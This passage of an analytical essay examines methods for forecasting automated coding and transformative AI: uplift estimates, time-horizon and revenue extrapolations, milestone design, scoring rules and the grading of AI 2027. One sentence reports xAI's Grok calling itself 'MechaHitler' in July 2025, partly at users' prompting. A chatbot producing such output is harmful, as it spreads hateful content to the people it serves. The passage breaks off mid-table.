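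Two survey results are a weak basis for a growth rate, and these two are not comparable. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different sample. The Project argues that even if staff exaggerate, the growth rate holds unless they have started to exaggerate more. This is true if they always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. But the first value is so close to 1 that a small error in it greatly changes the estimated growth. Uplift minus 1 doubled only 2.6 times if the true starting uplift was 1.5, but nearly six times if it was 1.05.

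People also mean different things by "faster". METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more *value* they created with AI. This can differ from time saved. With AI, an engineer may spend an hour building a dashboard that would have taken days by hand, but that they would otherwise never have built. An estimate of time saved would count those days, though the dashboard adds much less value. The median answers were between 1.4-fold and 2-fold, and METR doubts that the real gains were so large. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) instead estimated how long the AI-assisted work of seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on true uplift.

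Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% was only about two days, and the share was near 1% in the next two quarters, so most of the rise came in 2026. The models' estimates are rough, with the highest typically 2.5 times the lowest. They also can't show what the engineers would have done without AI.

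Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code output grows by a factor *M*, and coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, a standard economic model gives

**researcher uplift = M^β**

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers become 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps only with code. This figure barely changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other research work. If it is harder, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must speed up each hour of coding by more to explain the eightfold output. If it is easier, they spend more time coding and the speedup per hour must be smaller. In either case, the change in speedup nearly offsets the change in coding time.

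However, more code may not mean more useful code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code lowers the estimate of researcher uplift to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

In his calculation, AI makes each hour of coding eight times as productive, so the 2.8 is not a coding uplift. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2. A forecaster who collects estimates of "uplift" without checking whether they refer to coding, to research as a whole or to time saved on selected tasks will find much more disagreement than really exists.

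### The three-parameter uplift model

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred way to date the Automated Coder. Their simple version applies the basic doubling formula to uplift minus 1:

**months to arrival = doubling time × log2((threshold − 1) / (uplift today − 1))**

With Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months and threshold of 20, the different estimates of today's uplift give these dates:

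| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the number comes from | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | New developers in METR's second trial | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | Returning developers in the same trial | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |

Whether uplift is 1.2 or 4 is disputed, and the choice moves the date by about 20 months if the other two inputs stay the same. Small differences in uplift change the date most when uplift is near 1. The two results from METR's second trial differ by less than 0.2 but imply dates almost a year apart. With the first trial's uplift of 0.84, the model gives no date, because uplift minus 1 is negative.

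Dating each measurement correctly removes some of the spread. The table treats all four values as true in August, but METR's trial data were at least six months old by then. If uplift was 1.2 at the start of 2026 and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, uplift would have been about 1.6 by August. The Automated Coder would then arrive in late 2028 instead of May 2029. The same correction also moves the arrival date implied by the survey earlier, so the trial and survey forecasts still disagree.

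The threshold has less influence. Starting from an uplift of 2, a threshold of 10 gives 16 months and a threshold of 40 gives 26 months. The Project's full model implies a threshold of 32 in the median case, which would move Kokotajlo's date three and a half months later. He chose a lower threshold because the full model ignores that AI can do some coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people.

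A reader of the Project's blog raised the more basic objection that uplift measures how much AI helps human engineers, while the Automated Coder has to work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding work almost instantly and people still have to do the other 5%. The engineers would then be 20 times faster, which meets Kokotajlo's threshold, but the company still couldn't finish the work without them.

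The full model avoids this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so the curve must pass 100% at some point. The Project chose this ceiling because one of exactly 100% would leave some important tasks to humans forever, which it finds unrealistic. That seems right in the long run, but it doesn't establish how long the last few per cent will take. Halstead suggested that alignment and sound reasoning might improve more slowly than technical skill and hold the trend back. A forecaster could test the threshold by checking whether it becomes common, as uplift rises, for companies to complete whole projects without human engineers.

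### Starting from time horizon or revenue

The older version of the AI Futures Project's forecast uses METR's time horizon and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, and in it Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one year.

A simplified calculation shows how much this lets the forecast date vary. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in April 2026. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours would take nine more doublings. If each takes four months, the Automated Coder arrives in April 2029, almost a year later than in Kokotajlo's uplift calculation. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in the spring of 2028, almost exactly as in the uplift calculation. The uplift trend stays close to exponential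 for longer, so its date depends less on a judgement about how doubling times will change, but time horizon is easier to measure.

The revenue version estimates how much the leading AI company will earn when it no longer needs human programmers. The Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the index rises by about 15 points a year, extrapolating the trend gives tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold.

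If the threshold is 20 times present revenue, the company reaches it in 16 months at tenfold annual growth and in 22 months at fivefold. If the threshold is 100 times present revenue, it takes 24 and 34 months. The range of defensible thresholds is wide because nobody knows how much customers would pay for an AI that can replace programmers, or how quickly they would adopt it.

Company accounts are more precise than surveys about speed, but the revenue they measure is less directly tied to coding. A company can raise its revenue without building a better model, by giving customers more of its computing power or by charging more. In the early grading of AI 2027, revenue kept up with the forecast far better than uplift did, which is a reason not to rely on revenue alone.

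### Does agreement among the three methods add confidence?

In August 2026 all three versions gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, so he was struck that the versions agreed "independently", and he became somewhat more confident in the result. The agreement is some evidence for the result, because the three versions use different observations. If revenue had pointed to 2040, for example, that would have been a reason for doubt.

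The three versions together are weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be. Each uses its own indicator to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs, but all three use the same model to predict when that compute will be available. If data-centre construction slows, all three dates will change. Halstead noted that the model's input series hadn't been updated since December. Two of the versions also rely on related indices. One uses the Epoch index to link revenue to capability, and another uses Anthropic's internal version of that index to correct the survey trend.

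The same people also chose the inputs, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs. Each version also needs a guess at its threshold, and even honest forecasters who already expect coding to be automated around 2028 may find thresholds that fit that date the most plausible.

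If each of three dates has a standard error *s*, and the errors have a correlation ρ with one another, then

**standard error of the average = s × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)**

Suppose *s* is 12 months. Three independent methods would reduce the error to about seven months, but with a correlation of 0.8 it would fall only to about 11 months. Close agreement would then be unsurprising even if all the methods were wrong by a year or more, because they would typically differ from one another by less than eight months.

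Kokotajlo's fourth method was to estimate how fast the world was moving compared with AI 2027. He put the speed at about 75%, which gives an Automated Coder in mid-2027. He noted that 60% would give early 2028, and called this another interesting convergence. But the Project had just estimated the speed at 70% to 90%, so the 60% needed for the closer match is below its own range. The speed estimate is also based partly on uplift and revenue, which he had already counted.

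In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a *superhuman AI researcher*, which would let a company do without human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

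The August dates could still be right, since the new ones are forecasts too. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. But the forecasters moved their dates by a year or more because of one outside measurement, shortly after agreement among their own methods had made them more confident. METR's estimate was closer to independent evidence, because people other than the forecasters made it, with access to Anthropic's internal information. However, it is hard to check, since the published report leaves out some key findings. METR also wouldn't be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3.

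### From automated coding to transformative AI

An Automated Coder is still a narrower event than transformative AI. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so faster coding doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough formula, which Kwa uses:

**overall speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45**

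If coding uplift reaches 20 but AI helps with nothing else, and coding was half of a researcher's job, Kwa's model gives a researcher uplift of 4.5. With no extra compute, AI research then goes only 2.3 times as fast. If AI made *all* of a researcher's work 20 times as productive, research would go 5.2 times as fast, close to the fivefold speedup in Lifland's argument. Most of the difference comes from skills that coding uplift doesn't measure, such as choosing experiments.

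The formula can also be run in reverse as a rough check on the estimates of uplift. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's 2.5. The lower and upper ends of METR's range give uplifts of about 1.5 and 5. This suggests that the uplift is well above METR's trial results, but the range is too wide to show how far above.

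A 1.7-fold speedup is hard to reconcile with the view that AI does little for its own development. But Erdil doubts that software can keep accelerating when compute doesn't, and Anthropic's compute was growing all along. Even if he is wrong about that, his median was for the automation of all remote work. A company could automate its own programmers years before AI can do the jobs of most people who work at a computer.

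## Choosing milestones and scoring them

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It did not list the milestones it expected along the way. Anyone who wanted to test the forecast before 2027 had little to check except a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year.

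In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to supply the missing steps. He disagreed with Anthropic's forecast, so he had to work out where it differed from his own.

### What makes a milestone informative

A milestone needs a date and a criterion that both sides of a disagreement would apply in the same way. It must also be more likely under one view than under the other. "The best score on this benchmark will rise next year" is easy to check, but nearly everyone expects it, so it can't settle the disagreement.

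Amodei's 90% has a different weakness, which is that a company could reach a very high share of AI-written code with either a small or a large speedup. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's staff said that Claude sped them up by only 20% to 40%, at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

The wording of Anthropic's forecast ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge as soon as", so Greenblatt had to decide what it meant before scoring it. He interpreted it as a 50% chance by early 2027. He would count it as false if, by the start of July 2027, AIs obviously couldn't automate AI research, remote scientific research or most remote office work.

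He then worked backwards from March 2027, using AI 2027 as a template. The scenario reaches roughly this level of AI in September 2027, and he thought real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind it. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 real months, so each stage could take only about 60% as long. The result was this timeline:

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AIs can usually do inside the company |
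|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Engineering fully automated | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI research fully automated | All AI research |

Greenblatt himself gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%. For December 2026 he expected a speedup of 1.75 and tasks nearly a day long, which are roughly the steep timeline's values for March. The two forecasts are close in early 2026 and very far apart by September, so a September milestone tests them much better than a January one.

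Greenblatt also suggested checking the task lengths by halving METR's 50% time horizon. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Half of that is at least eight hours, a full working day, which Greenblatt had expected about seven months later. In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was reported as a working week, or about 20 hours when halved, while the steep timeline required task lengths of many months by then. Progress was therefore faster than Greenblatt had forecast, but much closer to his forecast than to the steep timeline.

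This counts against the steep timeline more than against Anthropic, which never endorsed it. Greenblatt assumed fairly smooth progress, so someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could reject his intermediate steps. Only the people who make a forecast can prevent this objection, by publishing their own intermediate steps.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that AIs would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five that they probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. For example, she expected AIs to be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. Pairs like this can reveal errors in either direction, because AIs could fail at the party or succeed at the wedding.

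### Measuring how much a milestone would tell us

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a way to compare possible milestones. It draws on interviews with 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an excellent forecasting record. Each started from a probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, then named nearer events that would change that probability a lot. The method works for any forecast.

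The calculation needs a measure of uncertainty. If someone gives an event the probability *p*, their uncertainty is

**−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)**

This uncertainty is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when they are certain either way. A milestone's value is the share of this uncertainty they expect to lose by learning whether the milestone happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A possible milestone for 2027 is that a company completes a large software project without human engineers. The forecaster thinks this has a 20% chance, and would move to 90% if it happened and to 40% if it didn't. Their uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 in the first case and to 0.97 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.87. Learning whether the milestone happened would therefore remove 13% of the uncertainty on average. A more dramatic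 event that would move them to 99%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would remove less than 1% on average.

McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated them. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting websites. But even the best question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty. One about revenue from deep learning removed 1.7%, and the best question from the websites removed 0.28%.

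These ratings are eight people's quick guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. The raters were also sceptical about the risk, and people who disagree about it tend to look for different evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people in two camps. The worried camp put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The worried camp mostly wanted to know about progress in making AI safe, while the sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of harm. A list of milestones written by one side may therefore do little to persuade the other.

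### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once a milestone has happened or its date has passed, the forecaster can score the probability they gave it. The *Brier score* is

**(probability − outcome)²**

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The *logarithmic score* is

**−ln(probability given to what happened)**

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. A forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of 0.36 if the event happens, and 0.49 and 1.20 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

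Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks a milestone is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%, where lower is better.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when someone gives a low probability to an event that happens. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Treated as single forecasts, these get similar Brier scores (0.95 and 0.84), but their logarithmic scores (3.8 and 2.5) are further apart. The logarithmic score is better when the difference between a 2% and a 9% chance matters, as it does for early arrival of transformative AI. Its drawback is that a single forecast of 0% for something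 that happens gives an infinitely bad score, which later successes cannot offset.

Forecasts given as ranges should be checked by how often the true value falls inside them. A range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should contain it 60% of the time. Planned Obsolescence gives Cotra's median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is at the upper edge of that range, but one result can't show whether Cotra's ranges are too narrow.

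### Scoring a date before the event has happened

A forecaster can start scoring a date forecast before the event happens. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, they can take the logarithmic score of the probability they gave to "later than 2027, or never".

Suppose that in 2025 one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. A rival gave it 3% for each year. Their scores would develop like this:

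| What has happened so far | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| No event by the end of 2026 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| No event by the end of 2027 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| The event happens in 2028 | 1.90 | 3.51 |

The yearly scores are added together. At the start of 2027, the early forecaster's *hazard rate*, the chance of the event in the coming year given that it hasn't happened yet, is 20/90, or 22%. If 2027 also passes without the event, the forecaster's total rises by −ln(0.78), or 0.25. If the event then comes in 2028, the total equals the logarithmic score of the 15% that the forecaster originally gave to that year.

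Until an event happens, forecasters who predict later dates score better, and someone who says "never" has a perfect score. Interim scores are therefore poor evidence for scepticism. A cautious warning also incurs little penalty. Cotra gave a 10% chance to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of 2026, so if it doesn't happen by then, her penalty for that forecast is only 0.11.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) handles unfinished forecasts more simply. It grades the claims in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and marks some as wrong, but it marks the forecast of AI that can do a researcher's work by 2027 as "open" because 18 months remained. This avoids giving early credit or blame, but progress could fall behind the essay's timeline for those 18 months without affecting the grade.

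### The pace multiplier

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how fast the world was moving compared with AI 2027, which a score for each prediction wouldn't tell it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore used a *pace multiplier*:

**pace = actual progress / predicted progress**

Pace is actual progress divided by predicted progress, so a value of 1 means on schedule. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, for a pace of 0.19.

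For an event, the forecaster can instead compare the predicted wait with the actual one. In AI 2027, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to reach that level, which is one third of the predicted pace. Counting to the end of June instead of the beginning raises this to nearly a half, and the Project's own figure was 44%.

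The score also depends on the scale used. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. If a company was predicted to grow from that value to $2.5 trillion but reached $1.4 trillion, it would have made 50% of the predicted gain in dollars but 73% of the predicted doublings. Doublings make more sense for anything that grows exponentially.

A pace can also be misleading if the starting value was wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks coding uplift is 1.2 and predicts it will be 1.5 a year later. The later value turns out to be 1.25, but new evidence shows that uplift was only 1.05 at the start. The actual gain was 17% of the predicted 0.3 if measured from the old starting value, but 67% if measured from the corrected one.

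This is the problem with the 17% grade the Project gave uplift. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of AI 2027's writers said that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, but from a lower level. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast growth rate, but the forecast level was still wrong, so a grader should report both.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still score below 85%. The pace of 0.19 for the SWE-bench milestone may therefore partly reflect faults in the benchmark's tests.

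### Adding the items up

The AI Futures Project graded 15 numerical predictions. When it averaged them within categories and then across categories, it got a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 items were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven each had a pace of 1 and the other eight, spread across four other categories, each had a pace of 0.55. The average would be 0.76 if every item counted equally and 0.64 if every category did.

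The Project preferred the category average because it thought compute was less central to tracking AI progress. It said that most of its uncertainty was about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which the capability measures show more directly. This is a good argument, and it led to the less flattering number, but the Project should have made it alongside the original predictions. A forecaster who chooses weights after seeing the results can move the total by 20 points without changing any data.

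An error in a chart had an even larger effect on one item. The 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the Project's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the Project had published, which it had drawn wrongly. Progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on the curve used. A track record should use the published curve, because readers relied on it, but the corrected curve is more useful for judging the model. The corrected curve was also one particular path, on which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, not the model's median.

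### The second grading and the trouble with grading oneself

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may be real, since revenue had grown quickly in the meantime. But the Project had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It didn't grade the Chinese company's compute, because it had too little data.

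Removing one bad result can raise an average a lot. If five items have paces of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.19, their mean is 0.70, and without the last it is 0.83. Dropping compute items that were on schedule would lower the mean, so the two totals alone can't show how much AI progress sped up. To find out, the Project would need to grade the same list on both dates.

There is a case for leaving old milestones out of estimates of the present pace of AI progress, because later progress can't affect their results. SWE-bench's mid-2025 score, for example, will stay the same however fast AI improves afterwards. But those results still belong in the record of how accurate the forecasters were.

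AI 2027 predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the first grading put the real lead at zero to two months. The Project also had to judge many predictions that had no number. For example, the scenario predicted that extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024 would no longer happen unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked, and the Project called this a potential counterexample without deciding whether it was one. In August, it judged the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

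The Project was fairly open about such failures and published its predictions and results in a spreadsheet. Still, people who grade themselves tend to look harder for excuses when they do badly. The Project's largest error in August was on public concern about AI, and it then wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. It also suggested in a reply to a reader that its grade for uplift was arguably too harsh. Both points may be correct, but an outside grader with rules set in advance would not have had to weigh them afterwards. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* goes some way towards such a system by inviting readers to register predictions in a survey run with another organisation, AI Digest.

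### Turning a pace into a date

If the pace stays constant, the forecaster can stretch the rest of the scenario by the same factor:

**actual months from the start = predicted months / pace**

In AI 2027, AI progresses from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times that pace, the 21 and 33 months become 32 and 51, so the same events fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project gave these later dates in its first grading.

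The Project then argued that these dates were too early, because it expects compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which should reduce the pace. If 20 months of a scenario remain, they take 31 months at a constant pace of 0.65. If the pace drops to 0.5 after a year, the first 12 months cover 7.8 months of the scenario and the remaining 12.2 take more than 24, for a total of over 36. Using its own model of the slowdown, the Project moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

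This way of dating treats every stage alike, although the later stages depend on AI speeding up research, which had barely begun when the Project measured the pace. The stretched scenario takes two years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for that step at the time was about one year, even though he expected automated coding later than it happens in the stretched scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts similarly complained that AI 2027 contains two stories, a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and that getting the first right is little evidence for the second.

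The blog had originally claimed that the rival views don't predict different things until very capable AI arrives. One of AI 2027's writers replied that there should be evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and the blog changed its text to say that the predictions don't diverge *much* before that point. If the revised claim is right, the pace multiplier mostly tests predictions that both sides would have accepted.

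### The predictions for the end of 2026

The first grading also picked out values from AI 2027 to watch during 2026. By autumn, the results were mixed:

| Quantity | AI 2027, end of 2026 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | Over $65 billion by the end of July |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.4 trillion, sought in September |
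| Speedup of AI software research | 1.9 | About 1.7, plausibly 1.2 to 2.4 |
| 80% time horizon | About three work weeks | Perhaps 7 to 10 hours in September |

The revenue figure is for Anthropic and comes from an unnamed source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). If the source is right, the milestone came at least five months early. But *Situational Awareness* had sketched revenue of about $100 billion, and its scorecard, written before most of this growth, listed the essay as behind. Because revenue can be ahead of one forecast and behind another, the claim that "AI revenue is ahead of expectations" means little unless it names the forecast.

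OpenAI's valuation looks likely to fall short of the prediction in AI 2027. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, a little over half the predicted figure. The milestone was also unclear, because one of AI 2027's writers later read the scenario as putting the valuation at $3 trillion in December.

METR's November findings at Anthropic are the source of the estimate for research, and their range easily includes 1.9.

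The time horizon is the clearest miss. The forecast was three work weeks, or 120 hours. If Astra's reported working week is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours, given the usual four- to sixfold gap between the two. That is about four doublings short of the forecast, or more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. But the same indicator was on schedule in the February grading, at 1.04. AI 2027's curve gets steeper every month, so horizons could keep growing at their old rate and still fall far behind it. The gap would be larger under the Project's newer model, because a version tuned to match AI 2027 reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026.

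The Project wrote in February that even these results would probably not make anyone highly confident about whether AI would start to take off in 2027.

### The 2025 survey

Grading one scenario can't show whether its writers were unusually good or bad at forecasting. In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below applies the pace multiplier to the median forecasts, using starting scores that include OpenAI's o3 (announced in December 2024) where available.

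| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The forecasts were mostly close. Progress was slightly faster than the median respondent expected, with an average pace of 1.15. The SWE-bench result was below the forecast here too.

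The large miss was revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the value at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have led to about $22 billion from a start of $6.4 billion. Measured in doublings, about half of the miss therefore came from the outdated baseline, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

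Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge their skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category, which can happen with any milestone that depends on a company's internal scale.

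Respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But this half predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean, as Lifland and Erdil do. If so, even perfect benchmark forecasts would do little to settle the dispute about when such machines will arrive.

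Cotra came third in the survey, but she was too optimistic about most benchmarks and, like the median respondent, greatly underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion.

### How well expert panels have done

The survey's median respondent was nearly right about benchmarks, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panels have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters. On four measures of AI progress, including the mathematical olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. The average logarithmic scores are about 2.6 for superforecasters and 1.6 for experts, so the experts did clearly better, although they were surprised too.

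The participants didn't consistently underestimate technological progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still did not beat the program. This is encouraging for trend-based forecasts over a few years, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

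A newer panel has made the same mistake over shorter periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three, so GPT-5.2's five were a smaller advance than they seem when given as a percentage. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached 33% about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

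In spring 2026, the panel predicted what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, somewhat below the four hours that Naam gives. The progress that the panel had expected to take eight months was almost complete before the survey closed.

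In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This result doesn't support trusting the people who were most accurate on the short-term questions about transformative AI, at least about its dangers.

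## Calculating the update when a milestone is late, early or absent

When a milestone's date passes and nothing has happened, how much people should change their views depends on what they believed beforehand and how likely the miss was under each explanation they took seriously, both of which can be written as numbers. Critics of the forecast tend to call it refuted, and its supporters tend to reply that only the timing was off.

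### One milestone and three hypotheses

Suppose a forecast claims that coding AI speeds up AI research, which in turn produces better coding AI. One of its milestones is that by the end of 2027 an AI can complete software projects that take a person a month. A reader assigns a probability of 0.40 to the mechanism being right and fast, with events keeping to the forecast's dates; 0.35 to it being right but slow, running at perhaps half the forecast speed; and 0.25 to it being wrong.

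Next, the reader estimates how likely the milestone is under each hypothesis. The fast version gets 0.70, because even a correct forecast can miss a single milestone by chance. The slow version gets 0.25. The hypothesis that the mechanism is wrong gets 0.05, because extra computing power might still produce such an AI in time.

*Bayes' rule* turns these numbers into new probabilities once the result is in:

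**new probability = old probability × chance of the result under the hypothesis / overall chance of the result**

For a miss, the fast version gets 0.40 × 0.30, or 0.12. The slow version gets 0.35 × 0.75, or about 0.26, and the wrong mechanism gets 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24. These add up to 0.62, which is the overall chance of a miss, and dividing each of them by 0.62 gives the new probabilities:

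| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the milestone by its date | After a miss | After a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism right and fast | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Mechanism right and slow | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
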